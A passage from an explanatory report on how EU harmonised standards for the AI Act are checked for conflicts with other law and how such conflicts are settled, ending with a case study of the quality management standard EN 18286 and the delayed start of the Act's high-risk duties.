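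The main issues the Commission has described publicly are drafting faults, and none is a conflict with data protection, equality or trade law. The drafts may have contained no such conflicts, but the reviewers also used a checklist that mainly covered other things. The full results are not public, though the Ombudsman asked to inspect them.

### Public enquiry

Outsiders usually first see a draft during the public enquiry, when national standards bodies collect comments, normally for 12 weeks. The Commission cites this stage as a chance for any stakeholder to raise a problem.

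People who comment on a draft standard can see little besides the draft itself. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents among the bodies that cooperate in the work. Their code of conduct bars participants from revealing, without consent, who made a remark that is not in the official minutes. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which JTC 21's inclusiveness group publishes to inform outsiders, warns that ongoing projects are confidential and refers questions to the national standards bodies. A data protection lawyer who wants to know why a draft requires providers to keep certain records cannot read the discussion behind that requirement.

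The alternative is to join a national body and see the papers as a member. Joining costs money and takes time. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to documents.

An enquiry works well when people who know the relevant law read the draft. Someone who knows the deletion duty in Article 4a of the AI Act would probably see that a bias standard should not require providers to keep sensitive test data. But national data protection authorities already have plenty to supervise and may not notice a draft labelled technical. Foreign governments can comment separately through the WTO's notification procedure, but it mainly covers laws.

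The timing also weakens this check, because if an AI standard skips the formal vote, national bodies cannot stop it after the enquiry.

### The final checklist

The last check before citation is the Commission's assessment of the finished standard. The Commission has used Ernst & Young, a consultancy, to assess earlier standards, but Ernst & Young also has staff on JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards. Its own officials use a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for the consultants. Its main criteria are these:

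- The requirements are coherent with EU legislation.
- The standard avoids interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.
- The text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and suitable, so that others can verify compliance objectively.
- The requirements concern the product's design and properties, and not the company's competence or resources.

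The European Commission's *OJEU citation EC checklist*, available through ETSI, adds that a standard must not imply a presumption of conformity with requirements that the law does not contain. A logging standard for the AI Act therefore could not be presented as proof of compliance with the GDPR's storage limits. Similar confusion surrounds ISO/IEC 27701. Committees can consult CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* for guidance on what to consider when they prepare a standard for citation.

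Two of the criteria can conflict. Suppose JTC 21 writes a clause on human oversight for hiring software. The AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. A clause that gives recruiters "enough time" to review each score leaves room for an arbitrary choice, because one provider may allow ten seconds and another ten minutes. Specifying three minutes would lead every assessor to the same result, but the committee would then have decided what "effectively" means in law.

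The committee could prescribe a method instead. It might require the provider to plant errors in a sample of scores and measure how many recruiters catch when reviewing at different speeds. Any laboratory could repeat that test. But someone must still decide how many missed errors are too many, and the provider will do so if the standard sets no limit.

Official guidance is a better solution, because the Commission can interpret the law with more authority than a private committee, and the standard can then supply the test. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to make up for late standards, but it has not promised that the guidance would include figures. Without figures, committees will probably respect the ban on interpreting the law and respond to the demand for clarity with detailed procedural instructions. That would fit the procedural focus Galvagna found in JTC 21's earlier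 work.

The criterion about products also fits AI poorly, because Article 17 of the Act regulates the provider's organisation, including its procedures and lines of responsibility. A standard that supports Article 17 therefore has to deal with the company. The Commission must have applied the criterion flexibly when it accepted EN 18286.

The first criterion is the most useful for finding conflicts with other law. A reviewer who takes "EU legislation" seriously should compare a bias standard with the GDPR and the equality directives as well as the AI Act. The wording does not cover WTO agreements, the European Convention on Human Rights or American export rules. An official who knows those rules may still raise them, but the list does not require anyone to check them.

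### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had not made the standard-setting process open, balanced and accountable. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect JTC 21's membership, including affiliations.

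Anjinho's sharpest question was about the Commission's statement to Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce, or for how they produce it. She found this difficult to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court of Justice relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final drafts, but insisted that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies.

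Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it is not a reason to withhold the experts' affiliations from the public, since publishing them excludes nobody. The Commission said that someone would first have to assess how publishing them would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

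In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts to be inclusive but left the issue of transparency unresolved. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies and how it would handle requests for their documents.

Anjinho found no maladministration and closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her reasons. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added several suggestions.

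The suggestions are not binding. Her finding was about the Commission's administrative conduct, so it does not show that the standards respect fundamental rights. Only one of the AI standards had been published by October, so she had little evidence of how the final assessment works in practice.

### What the UN human rights office recommended

The United Nations has examined the same problem for standards bodies worldwide. In 2021 its Human Rights Council asked the UN human rights office to study how technical standards for new digital technologies affect human rights. The office published its report, A/HRC/53/42, in June 2023.

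The office found that technical choices can help or harm rights such as privacy and free expression, and that many standards bodies are badly equipped to notice. Membership fees, travel and long technical discussions keep out civil society groups, especially those from poorer countries. Engineers rarely have training in human rights, and human rights experts seldom understand the technology well enough to propose wording. The office therefore recommended more open procedures, cheaper participation, more human rights expertise and proper examination of how a standard might affect people.

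It has since worked on new models for bringing that expertise into standards bodies. In September 2025 it published a study on the subject, *Making technical standards work for humanity*.

The office cannot require a standards body to do anything. It can persuade the states that belong to the ITU, but ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC answer to national standards bodies, many of them private. A government that wants those organisations to check drafts against human rights law has to convince its own national body first.

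### Human rights questions for internet engineers

Internet engineers have gone further than most in working out what such a check would involve. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that carry email and web traffic. In 2015 its research counterpart, the Internet Research Task Force, set up a group on human rights. The group's first major document, RFC 8280 by Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath (2017), examined how the design of existing protocols affects rights. RFC 9620, by Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever (2024), turned that work into guidelines for writing and reviewing new protocols.

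The guidelines consist largely of questions for reviewers, such as whether a protocol exposes information that would let a third party identify or block particular users, and whether it works over slow connections. Such questions can uncover problems that look purely technical. Early devices using IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, often built their address from a fixed hardware number, so a website could recognise the same laptop at home, at work and in a café. Engineers introduced temporary addresses in 2001 to prevent this.

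The human rights guidelines in RFC 9620 are voluntary, and the RFC is a research document, not an internet standard. Every IETF specification must include a section on security, but no rule requires one on human rights. Reviews therefore depend on volunteers with time to read a draft and on authors willing to listen.

One standards body's firm policy has limits, because another body can allow what the first rejects. The IETF declared in 2014 that mass surveillance was an attack its protocols should counter where possible. While it was revising TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to secure websites, some companies asked for a way to keep decrypting traffic inside their own data centres. Critics feared that others would use the same method for surveillance, and the proposal failed to win consensus in 2018. Later that year ETSI published a variant of TLS that allowed this kind of decryption.

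### What standards bodies have adopted

No major standards body is known to require a human rights review of every draft. Several already do some of what the UN office recommended, though they mostly began before 2023 and for their own reasons.

| Recommendation | Practice |
|---|---|
| Open documents and meetings | Anyone can read the IETF's drafts and mailing lists for free. ITU publishes finished Recommendations but reserves most working papers for members. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential. |
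| Cheaper participation | The IETF charges nothing to join its mailing lists. The EU pays four organisations to take part in European standards work, with yearly averages from €366,000 for trade unions to €1.65 million for small companies, across all subjects. |
| More human rights expertise | The Commission's request for AI standards refers to the need for expertise in fundamental rights. |
| Examination of effects on people | The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, has specialist groups review drafts for privacy and accessibility. The IETF's human rights guidelines are voluntary. |

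ISO, IEC and ITU held a summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025 and pledged in a joint statement to deepen their understanding of how international standards and human rights interact. The pledge is general, and SC 42 can still approve a standard without having a human rights lawyer review it.

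## How conflicts are settled

When these checks miss a conflict, someone has to decide which rule gives way. Treaty law has general rules for this, but they apply to states and were written for treaties. The EU has more direct tools because the Commission controls the step that gives a harmonised standard its legal effect.

### When two treaties collide

Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers successive treaties. If one treaty is expressly subject to another, the other prevails. Otherwise, if the same states have joined both, the later treaty prevails wherever the two are incompatible. If the membership differs, the answer depends on which two states are in dispute.

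Suppose countries A, B and C have a trade treaty that requires them to admit products meeting international standards. A and B later sign a privacy treaty that bans some of those products. Between A and B, the privacy treaty prevails. Between A and C, the trade treaty still applies because C is not a party to the privacy treaty. If C exports a camera that the privacy treaty bans, A breaches the trade treaty by refusing it and the privacy treaty by admitting it. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not release A from either obligation.

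Judges can often avoid a conflict between treaties through Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". For example, a judge can read a vague word in a trade agreement in a way that fits an environmental treaty.

The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, examined both articles in a study of whether specialised treaties on trade, the environment and human rights were splitting international law into separate systems. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish lawyer, finalised the study's report, *Fragmentation of International Law*, in 2006. The report defines conflict broadly, as any two rules that suggest different ways of dealing with a problem. Its main advice is to read the rules as compatible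 where possible and to rank them only when that fails. The more specific or the later rule then usually prevails. A few rules, such as the ban on torture, outrank the rest, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives duties under the Charter priority over those in other treaties.

Courts do not always accept that ranking. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the part of an EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a Security Council committee had linked to al-Qaeda. The EU had given him no reasons and no hearing. The judges tested the regulation against the EU's own fundamental rights and did not review the Security Council's decision. They would probably treat the passenger data rules the same way, since a Security Council resolution also backs ICAO's standards.

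Standards do not fit this scheme well. Because a standard is not a treaty, a judge could only rank the treaties behind it, such as a human rights treaty and the TBT Agreement. Article 30 also requires the two treaties to deal with the "same subject matter", and one can easily argue that trade and human rights are different subjects. Koskenniemi argued that the condition is met if carrying out one treaty affects carrying out the other. This reading is more useful because a state with two conflicting duties needs an answer however the treaties are classified.

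The rule that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one gives odd results, because the TBT Agreement took effect in 1995 but the standards it refers to keep changing. On a literal reading, a privacy treaty from 2010 would prevail over an ISO standard from 2024, because the treaty is later than the TBT Agreement. ICAO's 2020 rules on passenger records would count as older than every privacy treaty, because they rest on a convention from 1944.

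### *EC–Biotech*: which outside treaties count

A WTO panel had to apply Article 31(3)(c) in a dispute over genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving such crops and that several member states had banned crops the EU had already approved. In its defense, the EU relied partly on two environmental agreements, the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Cartagena Protocol, which lets importing countries act with caution when the science is uncertain. None of the three complainants had ratified the protocol, and the United States had not ratified the convention either.

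In its 2006 report the panel held that "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) means all the parties to the treaty being interpreted. For a WTO agreement, that meant every WTO member. Some members had not joined the two environmental agreements, so the panel did not have to take those agreements into account. A panel could still consult other treaties as evidence of a word's ordinary meaning, much as it would a dictionary. The panel declined to decide what would happen if all the countries in a dispute had joined the outside treaty. The EU lost mainly because of undue delays and because the national bans did not rest on proper risk assessments.

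A serious argument for the panel's approach is that the WTO agreements should mean the same for every member, and that a country that declined to join a treaty should not have its terms imposed on it through interpretation. But hardly any treaty includes every WTO member. Koskenniemi objected that, on this reading, the large multilateral agreements could almost never be used to interpret each other. He preferred to let judges use an outside treaty if all the countries in the dispute had joined it. The Appellate Body moved a little in his direction in its 2011 ruling on subsidies to Airbus, when it called for a "delicate balance" between an individual member's other obligations and a consistent reading for all members.

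The choice between the 2006 panel's approach and Koskenniemi's would matter if a WTO member challenged the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. Under the 2006 panel's approach, the EU could not require the panel hearing the case to consider the convention. Under Koskenniemi's, the EU could rely on it against Japan or Canada, which have signed it, once both sides had ratified it. The EU could not rely on it against China, which has not signed it, under either approach.

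### Refusing or narrowing a citation

The EU's main tools come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law on European standardisation. Under Article 10, the Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard that does not satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The standard then remains on sale, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity with those requirements.

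Nobody publishes a running total of refusals. The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) mentions "recurrent quality issues" in drafts but does not give the number of standards that failed. It reports an average of six years from request to citation, which does not cover standards that were never cited.

Industry sees the refusals as the main problem. *Less paper, more standards* (2025), by DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, says that Europe has enough standards but suffers from a "persistent failure of the citation process". DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) traced the delays to the Commission's reaction to *James Elliott*. The Commission's evaluators partly agree. They call the checks the Commission added after the Court's rulings necessary but accept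 that these checks made the process slower and more burdensome.

The standards bodies' own figures show where some of the time goes. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* compares drafting times in 2024:

| Origin of the text | Ordinary European standard | Harmonised standard | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in Europe | 2.6 years | 3.1 years | 0.5 years |
| Based on ISO or IEC work | 2.7 years | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |

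CEN and CENELEC blame the additional reviews. They have an interest in doing so, and the gap may instead arise because harmonised standards cover harder subjects. Still, it is more than three times as large for texts that begin at ISO or IEC, as one would expect if those texts often have to be reworked to fit EU law.

The Commission can accept part of a standard and exclude the rest. In January 2015 it cited the standard for excavators and other earth-moving machinery, EN 474-1, but excluded the clause on what the driver can see. A member state had objected that the clause, which relied on an ISO test, left blind spots where a driver could run over someone on foot. Manufacturers who followed the standard kept the presumption of conformity for the other clauses, but had to prove by other means that the driver could see enough. ISO published a revised version of the test in 2017.

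The same method would work for an AI standard with one bad clause. If JTC 21's standard on bias required providers to keep sensitive test data, the Commission could cite the rest of the standard and exclude that clause.

### Formal objections

A member state or the European Parliament can force the Commission to decide by formally objecting to a harmonised standard under Article 11 of the regulation. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not fully satisfy the law it supports. The Commission then consults a committee of national officials or other experts. If the standard has not yet been cited, the Commission can publish the reference, publish it with a restriction or refuse to publish it. If the standard has been cited, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, but only with the committee's backing under a stricter voting procedure. It can also ask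 the standards body to revise the text.

Objections to harmonised standards are rare. The European Commission posts them for comment on its *Notification system* web page, which lists 24 between the start of 2016 and the end of 2025, while the EU has more than 3,600 harmonised standards. Eight of the 24 came in 2023 and none in 2019 or 2021. All concern physical products, such as lifejackets, toys, breathing masks and gas burners, and none is about software. Some standards draw repeated objections, as the main toy safety standard did in 2017 and 2024.

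A low number of objections could mean that most standards are good, but the procedure may also put governments off objecting. The Commission's evaluators call it "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". Once the Commission has posted an objection, anyone can send comments, even people who cannot object themselves, usually within four weeks.

Article 11 also limits the grounds for objection. A government can object only that a standard fails to satisfy the EU product law it supports, which for an AI standard would be the AI Act. It could probably show this for a weak test of discrimination, because the Act itself requires providers to look for unlawful bias. An objection that a standard contradicts the GDPR's storage limits would be harder to frame, and one based only on the TBT Agreement would almost certainly fail.

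### Court review

Governments and EU institutions have two months to ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision on a standard. Germany tried this after it lost its 2014 case over extra national requirements for construction products. In 2015 it filed formal objections to several construction standards, including EN 14342 for wooden floors, which it said did not cover harmful chemicals that floors can release indoors. In January 2017 the Commission kept the reference to EN 14342 with a restriction that did not let Germany apply its own rules. Germany sued, lost in the General Court in 2019 and lost its appeal in December 2020.

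Companies and individuals can rarely challenge a citation directly, because they have to show that it affects them in a particular way. They usually start in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the EU measure is valid, as happened in the cigarette-testing litigation. A rejected job applicant would first have to sue someone, probably the employer, and persuade the judge that the outcome of the case depended on the standard.

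EU judges can annul the decision that gives a standard its legal effect, but they cannot rewrite the standard itself. Their rulings have changed how people obtain standards more than what the standards contain. According to the Council of the European Union, the 2024 judgment on free access had led to around 350 requests, covering about 500 standards, by March 2025.

### Common specifications

The remaining tool lets the Commission write the technical rules itself. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it may adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not meet the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It must also conclude that no suitable standard will be cited within a reasonable period. The conditions for the EU's other tools do not mention fundamental rights by name.

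The Commission first consults the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, and then a committee of member states votes on the text. A provider that departs from the adopted specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. A member state can complain that the specification does not meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission may amend it. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same point, it must repeal the specification.

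There is a precedent in medicine, where the EU has set technical specifications since 2002 for the tests that screen blood donations for HIV. Manufacturers have to try a test on thousands of donations, and it must correctly clear at least 99.5% of uninfected ones. Officials answerable to governments decided how many false alarms were tolerable and set the limit in a public legal text. A common specification could likewise set how large a gap between men and women is tolerable in a hiring tool, though judges could still find discrimination under equality law.

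Critics regard the Commission's power to adopt common specifications as a threat to international standards. In *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool in Its Quest for Cybersovereignty* (2022), Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, accused the EU of using standards to favour European firms. He saw common specifications as a way for the Commission to bypass the industry-led process and the international standards it produces. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) object more mildly. They argue that common specifications are less likely to reflect the views of all the independent experts, and want them used only in exceptional cases under defined conditions. They consider the wording of the EU's machinery law a good model and point out that the AI Act already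 has a similar article.

The charge of protectionism is weaker than it sounds on access, because an American company without a European office has no vote in JTC 21 either. Foreign governments could also comment on a draft specification through the WTO. China has already used this route to comment on the EU's plan to extend common specifications to other product laws, and the European Union (2026) replied in writing.

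Cory has a better case on content. The Commission has more freedom than a standards committee to depart from ISO and IEC texts, and the duty to justify any alternative to a common specification makes it look more like a technical regulation, to which Article 2.4 applies in full. *Common Specifications*, a brief by the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), says it remains unclear who will help draft these specifications and how they will relate to international standards. Basing the specifications on ISO and IEC texts would answer the trade objection but raise a copyright problem, since it is unsettled whether the Commission could then publish them for free.

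The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) makes the practical argument that companies need some way to be sure they comply when a standard is missing or urgently needed. This is a fair point for AI, where the high-risk rules were delayed partly because the standards were late. Galvagna's proposal adds the democratic argument that voters can blame elected governments for the result.

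The Commission is not reliably faster, though. The 2017 law on medical devices ordered it to adopt specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses and tattoo-removal lasers, and it did so in December 2022, more than a year after the deadline. The power to adopt specifications is therefore best defended as a reserve. It gives the Commission an alternative to citing a poor standard or waiting, and the standards bodies know that. If the Commission used it routinely, it would lose the free work of the engineers who know how the systems fail.

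### The reform proposed in October 2026

Delays in standard-setting appear on the EU's list of the "Terrible Ten" barriers to its single market, as EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012. It aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These are the changes that bear most on conflicts:

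| Proposal | Likely effect on conflicts |
|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines, with common specifications as a "targeted fallback" | Makes it easier to tell when the Commission may step in |
| Interim texts can support conformity before the full standard is ready | Companies get help sooner, but from a text that has had less checking |
| Other standards organisations can contribute, and outside specifications can be used under set conditions | More expertise, and more texts written without EU law in mind |
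| Free access to standards through dedicated repositories | Outsiders can look for conflicts without paying |
| Stronger duties on participation and transparency | Small firms, academics and civil society may spot problems earlier |

The proposal would also create a Chief Standardisation Officer, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). Adach wrote the commentary for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomed the plan. On 3 December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which two other business groups also signed, supported the aims but called for stronger representation of small companies.

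The consumer group ANEC had asked for something closer to a safeguard against conflicts. CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that ANEC wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and the Charter, and to set up a permanent multidisciplinary team to do this. Such a team could include a data protection or trade lawyer, which the current checklist does not require.

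The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the regulation. Their debate on the separate plan for common specifications in other product laws suggests some resistance. Parliament wants these specifications used only as a "last resort" to address urgent concerns, and only until the new regulation takes effect. It also wants to be able to tell the Commission that a specification falls short.

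### How eleven disputes ended

The table covers the main disputes described so far. Each duration runs from the first formal complaint, or from the rule that caused the dispute, to the decision that settled it.

| Dispute | What gave way | Who decided | Time | Was the standard changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sardines | The EU's naming rule | WTO judges | About 2 years, including the new EU rule | No |
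| Dolphin-safe tuna | The regional standard, which did not count as international; the US also had to widen its label rules | WTO judges | 10 years | No |
| WAPI | China's import requirement | The Chinese government, under US pressure | Under 6 months | No |
| Free access to harmonised standards | The Commission's refusal to disclose | EU Court of Justice | Over 5 years | No |
| Cigarette tests | The demand for a stricter method | A Dutch tribunal, following the EU Court of Justice | 8 years | No |
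| Public list of domain owners | ICANN's duty to publish | ICANN's board, under threat of fines | 15 years | Yes |
| Airline passenger records | ICAO's rule, for EU states only | EU governments | 7 months | No |
| Entity List and standards meetings | The US licence requirement | US Commerce Department | 5 years | No |
| Sensitive data in bias tests | Part of the GDPR's ban | EU legislators | 8 months from the proposal | No standard yet |
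| Excavator drivers' view | One clause's presumption of conformity | European Commission | Under 2 years from the 2013 edition | Yes, in 2017 |
| Wooden floors | Germany's demand for national rules | European Commission, then EU courts | 5 years | No |

The text of the standard rarely changed. Conflicts were usually settled by changing a rule that one government or organisation could amend alone, such as the EU's rule on tinned fish or the Commerce Department's licence requirement. The Codex standard on sardines and ICAO's rule on passenger records, which many countries would have had to renegotiate, stayed as they were. Legal rank explains the outcomes less well. ICANN's contract was only a private agreement, yet it stayed in place for 15 years despite European privacy law, until the fines became large enough to force a change. Cigarette testing fits the pattern less well, because the Commission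 could have changed the method alone but did not, and no court was willing to make it do so.

Judges took about two to ten years, while three of the settlements reached by governments or legislators took less than nine months. This does not prove that negotiation is faster, since cases often go to court because negotiation has failed.

These disputes are also skewed towards long and bitter cases, because only conflicts that left judgments, official decisions or press reports could be included. When an expert notices a problem in a draft and the committee rewords the clause, there is usually no public record. Standards probably change because of other law much more often than two times in eleven, mostly before anyone outside the committee has heard of the conflict.

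## One AI standard from start to finish: quality management under the EU AI Act

EN 18286 is the only AI standard that has gone from a standardisation request to citation. JTC 21 wrote it because the Commission had decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act. Officials found the mismatch before anyone could rely on the international standard as proof of compliance.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

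ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can adopt it. The organisation's managers write an AI policy and decide which activities it covers. They assess the risks and how the organisation's AI systems could affect individuals and society, then choose measures in response. An annex lists 38 measures, called controls, such as recording where training data came from. The organisation can leave out any control it considers unnecessary if it explains why in writing. It must audit itself regularly and correct what goes wrong.

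Article 17 of the AI Act covers some of the same subjects as the international standard. It lists 13 elements that a provider's quality management system must contain, including testing procedures, data management and staff responsibilities. But according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith's commentary on the European draft, the AI Office signalled as early as May 2024 that the international standard only partly matched the Act. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that the two systems differ fundamentally in their idea of risk and overall objective.

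ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, normally on the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its goals while using AI responsibly, whereas a quality management system under Article 17 exists to ensure that a provider complies with the Act. The European draft accordingly equates "quality" with compliance, which Smith notes surprises people who have not worked with regulatory standards.

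Smith also points out that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to choose from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission's checklist includes an equivalent criterion, so ISO/IEC 42001 would probably have failed the review even with a different definition of risk.

### One benefits tool under both standards

Suppose a software company sells a town's welfare office a tool that scores housing benefit claims for likely fraud. The office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The tool flags 600 claims, and the office suspends payment while staff check them. Staff find that 120 of the flagged claims are false. The other 480 claimants were honest and went six weeks without the money.

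Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company asks how this affects its objectives. If one in ten of the 480 complains and each complaint costs €50 to handle, the company loses €2,400. Its impact assessment should record that some claimants fell behind with their rent, and the company must take that into account. But the company sets its own criteria for accepting risks, so it could record the harm, classify the risk as low and keep its certificate. A conscientious company would do more, and a good auditor might question one that didn't.

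Under the AI Act, the company starts with the risk to claimants, and its own small loss is irrelevant. The tool wrongly flagged 480 of 9,800 honest people, about one in 20, and the harm to someone who cannot pay the rent is severe. The company has to reduce this risk as far as is technically feasible, and EN 18286 describes the organisation it needs to do that.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, using EN 18286 |
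|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Mainly harm to the company's objectives, informed by an assessment of effects on people | Harm to claimants' health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Measures | The company selects controls and justifies omissions | The company needs every element of Article 17 |
| Wrongful suspensions that come to light after the sale | The company handles them under its own procedures | The company must also report them to the authorities if they amount to a serious incident |
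| Outside check before the sale | An auditor, if the company wants a certificate | None required for this kind of tool |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage in the last row. Smith explains that providers of most high-risk systems check their own quality management, and that only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have had more outside scrutiny than one that follows EN 18286 but has never been audited.

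Neither standard settles whether one wrongly flagged claimant in 20 is too many. Under the AI Act, that question is part of risk management, which JTC 21 covers in a separate draft, prEN 18228. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the catalogue entry for that draft, describes it as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels. The European approach therefore changes whose harm the company must consider, but the company still sets the limit, and a regulator can challenge it.

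### From request to citation

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards in ten areas by April 2025 |
| Autumn 2024 | JTC 21 starts a separate project on quality management |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a new deadline of August 2025 |
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees unanimously on a draft |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC's technical boards adopt measures to speed up the AI standards |
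| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard gains legal effect through citation |

CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The first was hard to meet because the Commission set it before the Act was final and work on quality management started only about 16 months into the 23-month period. Judging by the dates, the committee waited for the final text and for a decision on ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2024 ETUC reported that JTC 21 had also declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC, because of the "specificities of the European context". The second deadline was unrealistic because it left about two months for work that was already late.

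In autumn 2025 the technical boards, which oversee the standards programme, first barred JTC 21 from starting projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete. In October they shortened the normal procedure in two ways. JTC 21 may now skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. A small group of experts who were already active, instead of the full working groups, would also finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that these decisions worried some experts and that JTC 21's chair prepared an implementation plan to address their concerns.

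EN 18286 seems to have needed neither shortcut. Its working group had agreed on a text by the day the boards' meeting began. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that includes part of the draft, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. If that record is right, national bodies voted on the final text.

The enquiry gave national bodies 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including ANEC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. The description of the standard's scope, at least, changed afterwards. The draft was for organisations that provide AI systems, and the later description adds that the standard is primarily for providers of high-risk systems.

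The Commission cited EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. Digital Policy Alert's entry mentions no restriction like the one the Commission put on the excavator standard.

### What the citation covers

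If the benefits company follows EN 18286, an inspector must presume that its quality management satisfies Article 17, but the presumption does not extend to the tool itself. Article 17 requires the company's quality system to include a risk management system, and no cited standard describes one yet, so the company has to design that part itself and defend it if challenged.

The citation does not protect the welfare office, which has its own duties as the tool's user.

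The Commission's 2025 request, which the compliance firm IBF Solutions has published, describes the presumption in Article 40 as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Those articles regulate AI systems and do not include Article 17, which regulates the company. The Commission evidently reads the presumption more broadly, since it asked for a standard on Article 17 and then cited that standard. No court is known to have tested that reading.

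The question is theoretical for now because the duties in Article 17 do not yet apply to any high-risk system. Providers will first need the presumption in December 2027, almost 14 months after the citation. Until then, EN 18286 can still matter through contracts, for example if a welfare office requires it in a tender.

### How late standards moved the law

The duties for most high-risk systems, including benefits and hiring tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In autumn 2025, providers still had no harmonised standard to follow. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on a fixed final date if that took too long.

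Parliament and the member states dropped this trigger and kept the final dates:

| Type of system | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, benefits and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment's recitals, on EUR-Lex, cite the delayed preparation of standards as a reason for the change. The European Parliament also mentions the slow establishment of national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the duties would originally have begun.

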